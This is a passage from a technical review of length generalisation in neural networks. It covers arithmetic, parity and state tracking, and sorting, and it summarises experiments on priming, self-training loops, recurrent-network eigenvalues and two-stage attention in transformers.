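The way primed networks fail supports this stricter reading. Priming with 35-digit numbers produced success at 35 digits but at no other new length, including shorter ones. When Jelassi and colleagues primed only even lengths, the network learned only even lengths, whereas a network that had learned a general procedure would not succeed at 34 digits and fail at 33. To cover every length from 6 to 35, they had to include examples of each, using 500 long numbers in total. Accuracy then exceeded 95 per cent at every length.

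But the short examples still help a great deal. The group argues that 500 long numbers alone would be far too few to teach multiplication at 30 different lengths. Priming therefore reduces the number of long examples needed to learn a new length, but someone must still supply correct answers at that length. In experiments by Henry and colleagues on other tasks, long examples did more, helping networks succeed at five times the training length.

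### Taking the long examples from a related task

The long examples may not have to come from the same task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on reversed addition with up to 16 digits, together with two helper tasks with up to 32 digits. The helper tasks were adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur. Networks trained on addition alone failed soon after 16 digits, while the best jointly trained ones kept working up to about 32. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, the longest length in training for any task.

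Together, these two helper tasks nearly supply the answer, because they contain the long sums in two parts. Transfer was weaker with only one of them. Less direct helpers also worked. Training on subtraction up to 32 digits extended addition beyond the 16 digits it was trained on, and training on multiplication with written steps up to 16 digits extended addition beyond 8.

The helper task apparently has to share part of the main task's procedure, since practice with long inputs is not enough by itself. In a control experiment, the helper task used the same format as addition but only required copying the first number, and addition did not improve beyond 16 digits. Training on long string reversals did not help with copying long strings. The group also identified which attention heads each task relied on by replacing each head's output with its average and measuring the loss of accuracy.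 In most cases, transfer was stronger when the two tasks relied on the same heads, but this correlation does not show that the shared heads caused the transfer.

The method is unreliable. Five networks trained on the same data from different initial parameters gave noticeably different results. Within a single run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits kept rising and falling during training, while accuracy on sums of up to 16 digits was stable. Transfer also weakened when the helper examples were more than twice as long as the main task's examples.

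Language pretraining has a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took published versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different stages of its training on text and code, and fine-tuned them on short sums. The later versions generalised better to longer sums, even though the model could solve almost none before fine-tuning. They suggest that ordinary text works as a helper task, but the experiment does not show which part of the text and code is responsible.

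### Training on the model's own answers

A network that generalises at least slightly beyond its training length can also supply the answers for its own longer training examples. Lee and colleagues first trained a network on correct answers to short problems. In each later round, a program generated 50,000 problems that were usually one digit longer, the current network answered them, and training continued on the old and new examples together. Half of the training samples came from the newest set. The method needed no correct answers to problems beyond the original length.

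With this simple loop, a network without position encoding went from adding 16-digit reversed numbers to adding 100-digit ones with nearly perfect accuracy. The loop also extended string copying from 10 symbols to more than 120. These gains are large for a network with no column labels, but they require many rounds of training.

The main danger is that wrong answers become training examples. If each round kept only 98 per cent of the previous round's accuracy, about 30 per cent would remain after 60 rounds. Lee and colleagues call the resulting collapse an error avalanche. When they deliberately corrupted some answers, networks kept working until the errors passed a certain level, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Realistic errors, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more harm than random answers. The networks also tended to memorise their mistakes, but could still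 generalise if the mistakes were few enough.

The group used two filters to remove errors without knowing the correct answers. The first discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch, because many wrong answers are missing digits or steps. For addition in normal digit order, this filter kept accuracy above 98 per cent up to 70 digits, whereas the loop broke down within 10 rounds without it.

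The second filter keeps an answer only if at least four out of five networks, trained from different random starts, agree on it. Separate networks rarely make the same mistake. On products of 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, the networks were right 31 per cent of the time on average, but 93.3 per cent of the answers that passed the filter were correct.

Multiplication needed both filters and a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that the network writes before its answer. In these steps, the network multiplied the first number by each digit of the second and kept a running total. Starting from 5-digit by 5-digit products, the loop without filters reached only 13.7 per cent accuracy at 6 by 6 digits after seven rounds. With both filters, accuracy was nearly perfect at that size, and at 9 by 9 digits after 31 rounds.

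A faster schedule reached 10-by-10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But the choice of the next problem sizes depended on the network's true accuracy on them, and measuring that requires correct answers, which the loop is meant to do without.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that a similar loop can work for a simplified one-layer transformer. The proof applies to tasks that involve updating a state through a series of changes, but not to multiplication. The length of problem the model can solve doubles at each stage, up to a fixed maximum.

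### Building long answers from short ones

If a network's direct answers to longer problems are too unreliable, a program may be able to assemble better answers from the network's answers to shorter problems. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with sums of 3 to 7 digits. Their program could, for example, combine 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. Networks trained on these assembled sums progressed to 23 digits over eight rounds, each of which added two digits. Training on the network's direct answers brought little or no improvement on the same schedule.

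Joining two sums gives a wrong result when a carry crosses the join. For 1160 + 2245, the program would join 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 to get 33105, but the correct answer is 3405. Filtering out such cases restored progress, and the networks still learned to solve test sums with a carry at that point, possibly because they had seen carries elsewhere in the numbers.

Filtering did not supply the missing correct examples in another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The training examples, made by joining shorter strings, never gave the correct answer when a run continued across a join. Accuracy fell almost to zero when such a run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. A model trained on examples it made itself can therefore appear successful overall while failing on the cases those examples leave out.

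Shin and colleagues also found that starting accuracy matters. In a route-finding task, networks that solved 99.4 per cent of single rooms at the start later averaged 80.9 per cent on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while those that started at 79.9 per cent averaged 19.4 per cent. Direct multiplication has an even worse starting point. Lee and colleagues report that networks trained without written steps generalise too poorly for their loop to work.

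### Why multiplication is hard without written steps

Small transformers that don't write out intermediate steps can fail to learn multiplication even when they are trained and tested on numbers of the same length. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer network to multiply 4-digit numbers directly, with the digits reversed. It got fewer than 1 per cent of the products right, although about 81 per cent of the individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better. The networks learned the first digit and the last three, but never the four in between.

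The middle digits of the answer combine the most information. The fourth digit from the right requires four products from its own column and a carry that depends on six more. The first digit is easier to predict because it depends mainly on the leading digits of the two numbers. Bai and colleagues found that eventually only the middle digits were still wrong, and further training did not improve them.

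The same two-layer design can represent a solution, so the obstacle is in how the network is trained. It reached 100 per cent accuracy when the group first trained it with written steps and then gradually removed them. It reached 99 per cent without any written steps when an additional training signal required it to predict each column's total, including the carry.

A small change of format can also help. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports that putting a space between digits raised accuracy on 4-digit products from 1 per cent to 89, 80 and 78 per cent in three runs. Each space may help by giving the network a position used only to predict the next digit. The network stored the carry there, and when the researchers replaced the stored values for a middle column with those from another problem, the digit usually changed to match the new carry. The remaining errors were almost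 always off by one. Neither study tested numbers longer than 4 digits, so these results are about learning to multiply and don't show whether the learned procedure works on longer numbers.

Written steps only help if the network can do each one reliably. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a small network wrote six correct partial products for 983 × 43 but added them to get 43,992 instead of 42,269. The network had to add as many as nine numbers in a single step, and it solved no multi-digit products. Lee and colleagues used a format that avoids this long addition by including a running total after each partial product.

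In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line. He arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up, and each cell in that column keeps a 0 or 1 and passes any carry to the next cell. Every update depends only on neighbouring cells, and the same rule applies everywhere.

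A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. Applying the rule repeatedly gave correct answers to every test problem, up to 4,096 binary digits. Rounding each value to a whole number after every step prevented small errors from building up. Transformers given the same grid learned the individual steps perfectly, but failed on larger grids when they had to repeat those steps. Wei attributes this failure to attention, whose weights change with the size of the grid.

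This is much further than priming or self-training has reached, but the network had less to learn because the grid already contained every digit-by-digit product and the training data gave the correct result of each step. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) also relies on records of individual steps, and some of its networks multiply 1,000-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most 5 digits.

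## Parity and running totals in transformers and recurrent networks

Parity needs far less working memory than multiplication because it takes only one bit to record whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. Researchers call tasks of this kind state tracking, which means updating a running result through a sequence of changes. Each step is trivial and the same at every length, so the difficulty of the steps cannot explain a failure on longer inputs.

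Modular addition keeps a running sum that starts again from 0 whenever it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Parity is the case where the modulus is 2. With a modulus of 5, the inputs 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 give the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.

Composing permutations means tracking how objects move through a series of rearrangements. Unlike in addition, the order of the steps can change the result. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short program in which the variables x, y and z start as 0, 1 and 2. The program swaps x with y, then y with z, then x with y again, so the values become (1, 0, 2), then (1, 2, 0), then (2, 1, 0). If both x–y swaps came first, x would end as 0 instead of 2.

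### One repeated step or one solution per length

A recurrent network can solve parity with a single number as its state. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, give the update hₜ = a(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ). When the input is 0, a = 1 and b = 0, so the state stays the same. When the input is 1, a = −1 and b = 1, so h becomes 1 − h. Starting from 0, the input 1, 1, 0, 1 produces the states 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that the number of 1s is odd. The rule does not depend on the length of the input, so it works at any length.

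A transformer has no state to update, but suppose one of its layers computes the share of 1s in the input by averaging. A share of 0.2 means one 1 in a string of five bits, which is odd, but two 1s in a string of ten bits, which is even. Later layers therefore need a different rule for each length, and a model that learns the rules for lengths up to 40 has not learned the rule for 41. Real transformers can do more than take one average, but Grazzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers learned shortcuts for state tracking that failed on longer inputs.

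### Ranking architectures by the memory a task needs

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. They grouped the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the memory a machine needs to solve them. Regular tasks, such as parity, need only a fixed number of states. Context-free tasks need a stack, where the machine can read only the top item, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape, where it can read any item.

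The group compared a transformer, a plain recurrent network, versions of that recurrent network with a stack or a tape, and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its state keeps. The scores below are percentages of correct output symbols, from the best of ten random starts.

| Task | Memory needed | Plain recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer | Guessing |
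|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fixed states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 50 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | Fixed states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 20 |
| String reversal | Stack | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 50 |
| String duplication | Tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 50 |
| Sorting a few symbols | Tape | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 20 |

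The plain, stack and tape networks mostly succeeded where the hierarchy predicts, with exceptions such as binary multiplication, which no network solved. The transformer did not fit the ranking, since it could sort but not compute parity. More training data did not help architectures generalise on tasks beyond their level, even when they fitted the training data perfectly.

The group also examined the internal states of a recurrent network trained on parity. The states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running result and the last bit. Two clusters would have been enough, but four still amount to a finite-state machine, which is good evidence that the network had learned a general rule.

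Delétang and colleagues suspected that position encodings caused the transformer's failures, because the values in its first layer looked completely different at length 150 than at length 40. This explanation is less convincing for parity, where the order of the bits doesn't matter and a network could ignore position. The reported score is also the best of five encoding options, including no encoding.

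### Why one changed bit causes trouble

Hahn and Rofin (*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, 2024) trace the difficulty of parity to its sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Parity has a sensitivity of n on every n-bit string, because flipping any one bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity of a majority vote grows only with the square root of n, and returning the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

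Attention averages over all n positions, so changing one bit typically shifts the values elsewhere by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this shift enough to produce the opposite answer. Layer normalisation, a standard operation, can do this because it divides a set of values by their spread, which magnifies them greatly when the spread is small. Hand-built transformers can compute parity at every length this way, but training does not find such solutions.

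The magnification also applies to small errors in the parameters. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, a tiny random change to its parameters ruins its answers on long enough inputs. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the average squared change in the output is at least about 1, and always answering 0 would give a squared error of 1. Since training ends near a solution rather than exactly on it, a network can be accurate at the training lengths but useless at much longer ones.

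In experiments at lengths from 4 to 30, small random changes to the parameters did more damage to parity networks as the length increased. The damage was orders of magnitude smaller for majority voting and other less sensitive tasks, and hardly grew with length. The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs, so it does not predict the length at which a given network will fail. It also assumes that every position attends to the whole input, which is not true of transformers that generate text. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* reaches the same conclusion about parity by a different argument, based on the fact that no program in C-RASP, a small formal language of counting programs, can compute parity.

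Writing out the running totals removes the sensitivity problem, because each new total depends only on the previous total and one input bit. Hahn and Rofin found that networks trained this way tolerated small parameter changes even at lengths of about 300. But the network still has to find the right bit at each step, and it can fail to do this on longer inputs for reasons unrelated to sensitivity.

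### How much training data each network needs

In more than 200,000 training runs, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how many examples different networks need to learn state tracking at the training lengths, then tested whether the solutions worked on longer inputs. The main task was modular addition, with moduli from 2 to 100 and maximum lengths from 5 to 30. They also studied permutations of five objects. They compared a six-layer transformer with a single-layer LSTM and a single-layer dense linear recurrent network, in which each input selects a full matrix that multiplies the state.

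The group varied what the network had to write. With answer-only supervision, it reads 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and writes only the final total, 0. With chain-of-thought supervision, it reads the whole input and then writes the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. With aligned supervision, it writes each total as soon as it reads the corresponding number.

They also used three distributions of training lengths. In the fixed distribution, every example has the maximum length. In the uniform distribution, all lengths from 2 to the maximum are equally likely. In the short-to-long distribution, all the sequences of one length appear before any longer ones.

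For each combination, the group searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs almost eliminated the error on new examples of the training lengths. The runs combined three learning rates with five random seeds, so the results show what is possible rather than what is typical. These are the numbers of examples needed for parity with uniform lengths of up to 10 bits:

| Network | Answer only | Chain of thought | Aligned |
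|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 549 | 198 | 313 |
| LSTM | 21 | 692 | 4 |
| Dense linear network | 27 | 511 | 2 |

With answers alone, the transformer needed more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings of two to ten bits. When the maximum rose to 20 bits, it failed to learn from answers alone even with the largest training set, while the LSTM needed 64 examples and the dense network 38. Recurrent networks need so few examples with aligned supervision because the parity update has only four cases, two states times two inputs, and a single ten-bit example contains ten labelled updates.

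Transformers did best with a chain of thought, because they can read the previous total and add one number to it. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, they needed about 1,700 examples with a chain of thought and 2 million with aligned supervision. In the aligned format, a transformer cannot read its earlier totals and has to compute each one from the inputs in a single pass.

### Whether learning one length helps with another

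With chain of thought, the transformer's results depended heavily on how sequence lengths were distributed in the training set. To learn addition modulo 5 with up to 10 numbers, it needed 30 examples when all had the maximum length, about 1,100 when lengths were uniform, and 2.4 million when the examples went from short to long. There are about 2.44 million sequences of two to nine numbers, so in the last case the transformer apparently learned the ten-number problems only once the training set included nearly all the shorter ones.

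Recurrent networks could learn much more from short examples. With answers alone and short-to-long training, an LSTM learned parity up to 30 bits from 16 examples. Those examples can't have been longer than four bits, because there are 28 strings of two to four bits and the group held back at most a fifth of them for testing. Short examples help here because a wrong answer after three bits can come from a mistake at only a few steps. With aligned supervision, long examples were more useful, since each contained more labelled steps. For addition modulo 5 with uniform lengths, the LSTM needed 153 examples when the maximum was 5 numbers but only 47 when it was 30.

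Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this transfer between lengths with a sharing factor. They totalled the examples needed to train a separate network for each length, then divided by the number needed to train one network on all lengths. A factor well above 1 means that training at one length helps with others. A factor near 1 suggests that the network learns a separate solution for each length, and a factor below 1 means that the lengths interfere with each other.

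Transformers had factors of about 1 or less in every format. For addition modulo 5 with a chain of thought, the factor was 0.28, so one transformer trained on all lengths needed over three times as much data as separate transformers for each length needed in total. Both recurrent networks had factors well above 1 with answer-only and aligned supervision. The results for permutations of five objects showed the same pattern.

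The sharing factor also matched performance on longer inputs. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, transformers scored close to 0 at twice the maximum training length in all three formats, including the answer-only format, where they had already struggled at the training lengths. With aligned supervision and fixed or uniform lengths, both recurrent networks scored at least 0.98 for every modulus. Their answer-only results were less reliable. The LSTM scored 1.00 on parity after training with uniform lengths up to 20 bits, but 0.02 after training with lengths up to 30 bits.

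The main transformer followed the design of GPT-2, which uses learned absolute position labels. The labels for positions beyond the training length were untrained, which could explain some of its failures on longer inputs. But Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, found the same weakness in a transformer with rotary encoding. It learned parity and addition modulo 6 on sequences of up to 60 inputs, the training limit, but failed on longer ones.

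### Why recurrent networks fail with a chain of thought

Recurrent networks did badly in the chain-of-thought format, even though their design is well suited to keeping a running total. At twice the training length, they mostly scored close to 0, and their sharing factors fell to about 1.

Recurrent networks have trouble with this format because they read the entire input before writing the first total, and by then they can no longer look back at the first number. Keeping only the running total is not enough, because the network has to write every total, starting with the first. Its state must therefore hold the whole input. For 30 numbers modulo 5, this takes about 70 bits of memory, compared with less than 3 bits for the running total. Longer inputs need more memory, but the state has a fixed size.

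Ebrahimi and colleagues call this a recall bottleneck. Aligned supervision avoids it because the network writes each total while the number is still available. Written steps can therefore help one architecture and harm another, depending on whether their order suits each architecture's memory.

### Which linear recurrent networks can track state

Ordinary recurrent networks are slow to train because each state depends on the one before. Linear recurrent networks speed up training by restricting the update to hₜ = A(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ), where the input selects a matrix A and a vector b. Combining two such updates gives another update of the same form, so a computer can combine many of them in parallel. Mamba and DeltaNet are well-known examples.

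This restriction can leave a network unable to track state. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, Mamba and a related design, S4, cannot compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations of five objects. Ordinary recurrent networks with one layer learn the task easily.

Standard Mamba cannot compute parity on arbitrarily long strings. Its matrices are diagonal, so each step multiplies every number in the state separately, by a factor between 0 and 1. On a string of 1s, the correct answer alternates between odd and even, but every step multiplies by the same factor and adds the same number. The state therefore moves steadily towards a limit, or grows without bound if the factor is exactly 1. Eventually a computer with finite precision cannot distinguish one state from the next.

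Grazzi and colleagues generalise this result by proving that parity requires at least one negative or complex eigenvalue. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses, and for a diagonal matrix they are the entries on the diagonal. Replacing each factor s in Mamba with 2s − 1 widens the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. The models were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 256. With the wider range, the best parity score from three runs rose from 0.000 to 1.000 for Mamba and from 0.017 to 1.000 for DeltaNet, where guessing scores 0.

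Counting modulo 3 requires a state that returns to its starting point after three steps, which a change of sign cannot provide. A rotation by 120 degrees does this, and it has complex eigenvalues. Two successive reflections can produce such a rotation. DeltaNet's matrix can be a single reflection, which can swap two objects, but more complicated permutations need several.

Multiplying two diagonal matrices gives the same result in either order, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single diagonal layer, even with the added term b, can track only groups of changes whose order does not matter. More layers help if the task can be split into stages within which order does not matter. Permutations of three objects can be split this way and need two layers, but permutations of five objects cannot.

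| Transition matrix | Example | What it can track |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, factors from 0 to 1 | Mamba | Not parity |
| Diagonal, factors from −1 to 1 | Modified Mamba | Parity, but not counting modulo 3 |
| Diagonal, complex factors | AUSSM | In one layer, any group of changes whose order does not matter |
| One reflection per input | Modified DeltaNet | In one layer, permutations made one swap at a time |
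| Several reflections per input | DeltaProduct | Any finite-state rule, given enough layers and reflections |

The experiments broadly agree with these limits. A one-layer modified DeltaNet learned to track five objects when each input was a single swap. With arbitrary permutations, which can require four swaps per input, none of the models Grazzi and colleagues tested could handle even 30 inputs, although they had trained on 32. In *Yggdrasil* (2026), each layer instead selects its matrix from a stored collection, a design that can represent every finite-state machine. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), newer linear designs such as RWKV-7 and PD-SSM also have matrices suited to harder state tracking, but their fixed-size states still limit recall.

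### Small errors that add up

A network that can represent the right rule may still drift from it. Chung and colleagues prove that linear updates cannot correct certain errors. In the parity rule above, each 1 changes h to 1 − h. If the state starts at 0.1 instead of 0, it goes to 0.9, then back to 0.1. The error never shrinks, and if every step adds a little more error, the state eventually lies closer to the wrong answer. An ordinary recurrent network can prevent this with a nonlinear function that moves nearby values back towards the correct state. Rounding served the same purpose in Wei's multiplication network.

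Chung and colleagues tested 13 recurrent models on parity, addition modulo 6 and permutations of three objects. They trained the models on sequences of up to 60 inputs, tested them on up to 1,000, and recorded the longest length at which accuracy was at least 90 per cent. The two models with nonlinear updates reached 1,000 on every task with every random seed. Mamba with negative factors reached 1,000 on parity but at most 200 on the other tasks. Parity tolerates more error because its two states can be far apart.

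One linear model did reach 1,000 on permutations, but its results varied widely between seeds. For models that eventually failed on permutations, the group measured the spread of states with the same meaning relative to the distance between states with different meanings. The point at which this ratio reached one half predicted how long the model would keep working, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Nonlinear updates prevent this drift, but they don't allow the exact parallel computation that makes linear networks fast.

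### Combining neighbouring pieces

Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, make the computation parallel in another way, with a network that repeatedly combines neighbouring pieces of the input in pairs. For parity, it could split 1101 into 11, which is even, and 01, which is odd, and then combine even and odd to get odd. The same learned operation combines every pair, and 500 symbols need nine rounds.

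This gives the same result as reading from left to right if the operation is associative, meaning that (a ∘ b) ∘ c equals a ∘ (b ∘ c). The designers encourage associativity by basing the operation on a sum, but they do not guarantee it. Associativity alone is not enough, since a plain sum scored only 32.6 per cent on modular arithmetic, while the full learned operation scored 100 per cent.

The group trained the network on inputs of length 1 to 40 and tested it on lengths 41 to 500. It averaged 100 per cent accuracy on 18 of 21 finite-state tasks. In the other three, the network had to decide whether brackets were balanced and never nested more than 6, 8 or 12 deep, and its accuracy was 98.5, 98.1 and 96.0 per cent respectively. On ListOps, however, which involves evaluating nested lists of operations, accuracy fell on longer inputs for every architecture tested, and other tree-based networks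 did better than this one.

On the bracket tasks, training on longer examples improved accuracy. At depth 6, accuracy reached 100 per cent when the maximum training length rose from 40 to 60. At depths 8 and 12, it reached at least 99.9 per cent with a maximum length of 100. An ordinary recurrent network also tended to improve with longer examples, though its results at depth 12 varied more between runs.

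Pert and colleagues suggest that short strings contain too few of the combinations the network needs. They sorted pieces of bracket strings into types by their effect on the nesting depth and counted how often each pair of types occurred together. For depth 6, many pairs were rare in strings of 10 to 40 symbols but common in strings of 480 to 500. This matches the pattern of errors but does not prove that the rarity of these pairs caused them.

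The same idea may explain why very short examples can be enough for parity. Each piece of a parity string is either odd or even, and all four combinations of two pieces occur in two-bit strings. By contrast, a balanced string that twice climbs to a depth of 12 and returns to zero needs at least 48 brackets, so it cannot appear in a training set whose strings have at most 40.

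## Two ways a transformer learns to sort

Long lists are harder to sort than short ones partly because their numbers lie closer together when both contain distinct whole numbers from the same range. This makes it harder to tell which number comes next. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained networks that all sorted 16 numbers perfectly. Some also sorted lists 16 times as long almost perfectly, while others failed. The networks had the same design and saw the same training data in the same order, so they differed only in their random initial parameters.

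Each network was a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no position encoding. Given 41, 7, 19 and a separator, it had to write 7, 19, 41. After writing 7, for example, it had to find the smallest number in the list larger than 7. A single attention layer can do this, so the task did not require the second layer. Most of the training lists had 16 numbers, typically from a range of 1 to 256, and the tests used every length up to the size of the range. Training continued on fresh random lists long after accuracy reached 100 per cent, until the error was close to zero.

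### Sorting with one attention layer or two

To find out how the trained networks sorted, the group removed the second attention layer from each network and retested it (ablation). Some networks still sorted every list of the training length and others sorted almost none, with hardly any in between. Removing the first attention layer made every network fail. The group calls networks that still sort without the second layer single-stage, and the others two-stage. Only the two-stage networks worked on longer lists.

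In a single-stage network, attention finds the next number only roughly. It usually gives the most weight to the right number but also some to slightly larger ones, and the rest of the network apparently computes the answer from this mixture. On average, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4 per cent of the attention at the training length, and 8.7 do at eight times that length. In the first layer of a two-stage network, the average rises only from about 1.5 to 3.1.

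In two-stage networks, each attention layer's role depends on the gap between the current number and the next one. If the next number is only one higher, most of these networks can find it without the second layer. At larger gaps, the first layer attends more to the separator and to numbers already written, which cannot be the answer. The researchers also forced each layer to attend to a number they chose. At a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer's direct contribution almost never changed the output, while redirecting the second layer nearly always did.

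The first layer also seems to narrow the second layer's search, perhaps by supplying an upper limit. When the current number was 250 and the researchers varied which larger number the first layer attended to, the second layer usually attended to a number between 250 and that larger number. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most to the right number about 99.5 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for the first. The researchers suggest, but have not shown, that the narrower search explains this difference and also helps with longer lists.

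### Why close numbers become common

If a program draws K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). The chance that two neighbours differ by exactly 1 is K/N. For numbers from 1 to 256, this gives:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Neighbours that differ by 1 | Chance that four gaps in a row are all 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 1 in 96,000 |
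| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 1 in 4,900 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1 in 275 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 1 in 16 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | Certain |

A list of 16 numbers contains, on average, about one pair that differ by 1. A network therefore has to handle isolated close pairs to get almost every training list right. Longer runs of consecutive numbers are much rarer, so a network can fail on them with almost no effect on its training error. In lists of 128 numbers, such runs are common. A list of 256 must contain every number in the range, so the correct output is always the numbers from 1 to 256 in order.

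Single-stage networks cannot sort lists of consecutive numbers even at the training length, but two-stage networks can. This is good evidence that crowding contributes to the failure on long lists, because it causes errors without any change in length. A test at the training length could therefore have identified the networks that would fail on long lists, if it had included lists of consecutive numbers.

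### Changing the training length

Longer training lists contain more close numbers, so they should reduce this weakness. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of several lengths from 4 to 64. With lists of 16 or more, every two-stage network generalised almost perfectly to 256 numbers. With shorter lists, none generalised perfectly, and results varied widely. Among the two-stage networks trained on four numbers, those whose first layer attended more to the input at gaps of 1 did better on 256 numbers, with a correlation of 0.77. This supports the idea that dividing the work by gap size helps, although a correlation cannot prove it.

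Single-stage networks also handled close numbers better after training on longer lists. On lists made up entirely of consecutive numbers, they got 89 per cent of the numbers right after training on lists of 32, and all of them after training on lists of 64. But long training lists contain few large gaps. Every network could handle gaps up to a certain size, usually larger for two-stage networks than for single-stage ones, and failed abruptly beyond it. This limit fell as the training lists got longer, so training only on long lists can make a network worse at sorting numbers that are far apart, as they typically are in short lists. Four numbers from 1 to 256, for example, are about 51 apart on average.

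As the training lists got longer, the two-stage solutions improved, but the proportion of networks that learned them went up and down.

### Steering the network towards one solution

The relative size of the two layers' initial parameters had a much clearer effect. In an experiment with numbers from 1 to 128, both layers began with random parameters of typical size 0.01, and 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All 100 did when the group increased the second layer's initial size to 0.013, and none did when they increased the first layer's to 0.012 instead.

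A plausible reason is that a layer with larger initial parameters learns faster. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has learned anything useful, little error remains for the second to learn from. Making the second layer's initial parameters too large can also do harm, as a few of the steered networks relied too heavily on that layer and did worse on long lists. Random seeds also matter for addition. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that networks fall into two groups, one that generalises and one that does not.

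The difficulty of the task relative to the size of the network also affects which solution the network learns. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, but most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. With numbers up to 256, every network with 32-entry vectors became two-stage and none with 80-entry vectors did. Widening the network made it less likely to generalise, presumably because the first layer could then do the task alone.

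Single-stage networks failed only when they had one attention head per layer. With two heads per layer, all the networks generalised to long lists, including single-stage networks and those with only one layer. The benefit seems to come from having a second attention operation, whether in the same layer or the next. Language models have many heads in each layer, so they may not have this weakness.

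### The opposite result for finding the smallest number

Finding the smallest number in a list is the first step of sorting it, but the single-stage networks generalised better on this task. The group trained the same two-layer design on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Both kinds were accurate at that length, but two-stage networks did worse when many numbers were close to the smallest, and single-stage networks did worse on some lists with repeated numbers.

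As lists get longer, the numbers near the smallest quickly become more crowded. The second-smallest number is about 240 above the smallest in a list of 16, but only about 16 above it in a list of 256. Repeats of the second-smallest number, which compete directly with the smallest for attention, still occur in only about 6 per cent of lists at that length. Longer lists therefore mainly expose the weakness of the two-stage networks. This explanation is less certain because Gatmiry and colleagues have not analysed these networks as closely as the sorting ones.

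In a third task, the network received a set of coin values and an amount, and repeatedly subtracted the largest coin that did not exceed what was left. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and an amount of 29, it should write the remainders 17, 5, 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets, but the link was weaker and the two kinds of network were less distinct.

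The solution that used fewer layers generalised better at finding the smallest number but worse at sorting. This contradicts the common view that simpler solutions generalise better, at least by this measure of simplicity. Generalisation depended on whether the inputs that a solution handled badly became more common as the lists grew. Simplicity helped in the parity example for a similar reason, because a machine with two states suited the task.

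### How attention spreads over longer inputs

In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to sort up to eight numbers and found two problems on longer lists. The networks confused close numbers, and their attention blurred after the eighth number of the output, which often made them write the same number repeatedly. A standard transformer sorted fewer than 10 per cent of 100-number lists correctly. The researchers then trained a network to hide each number after writing it, which let it sort 100 numbers without error.

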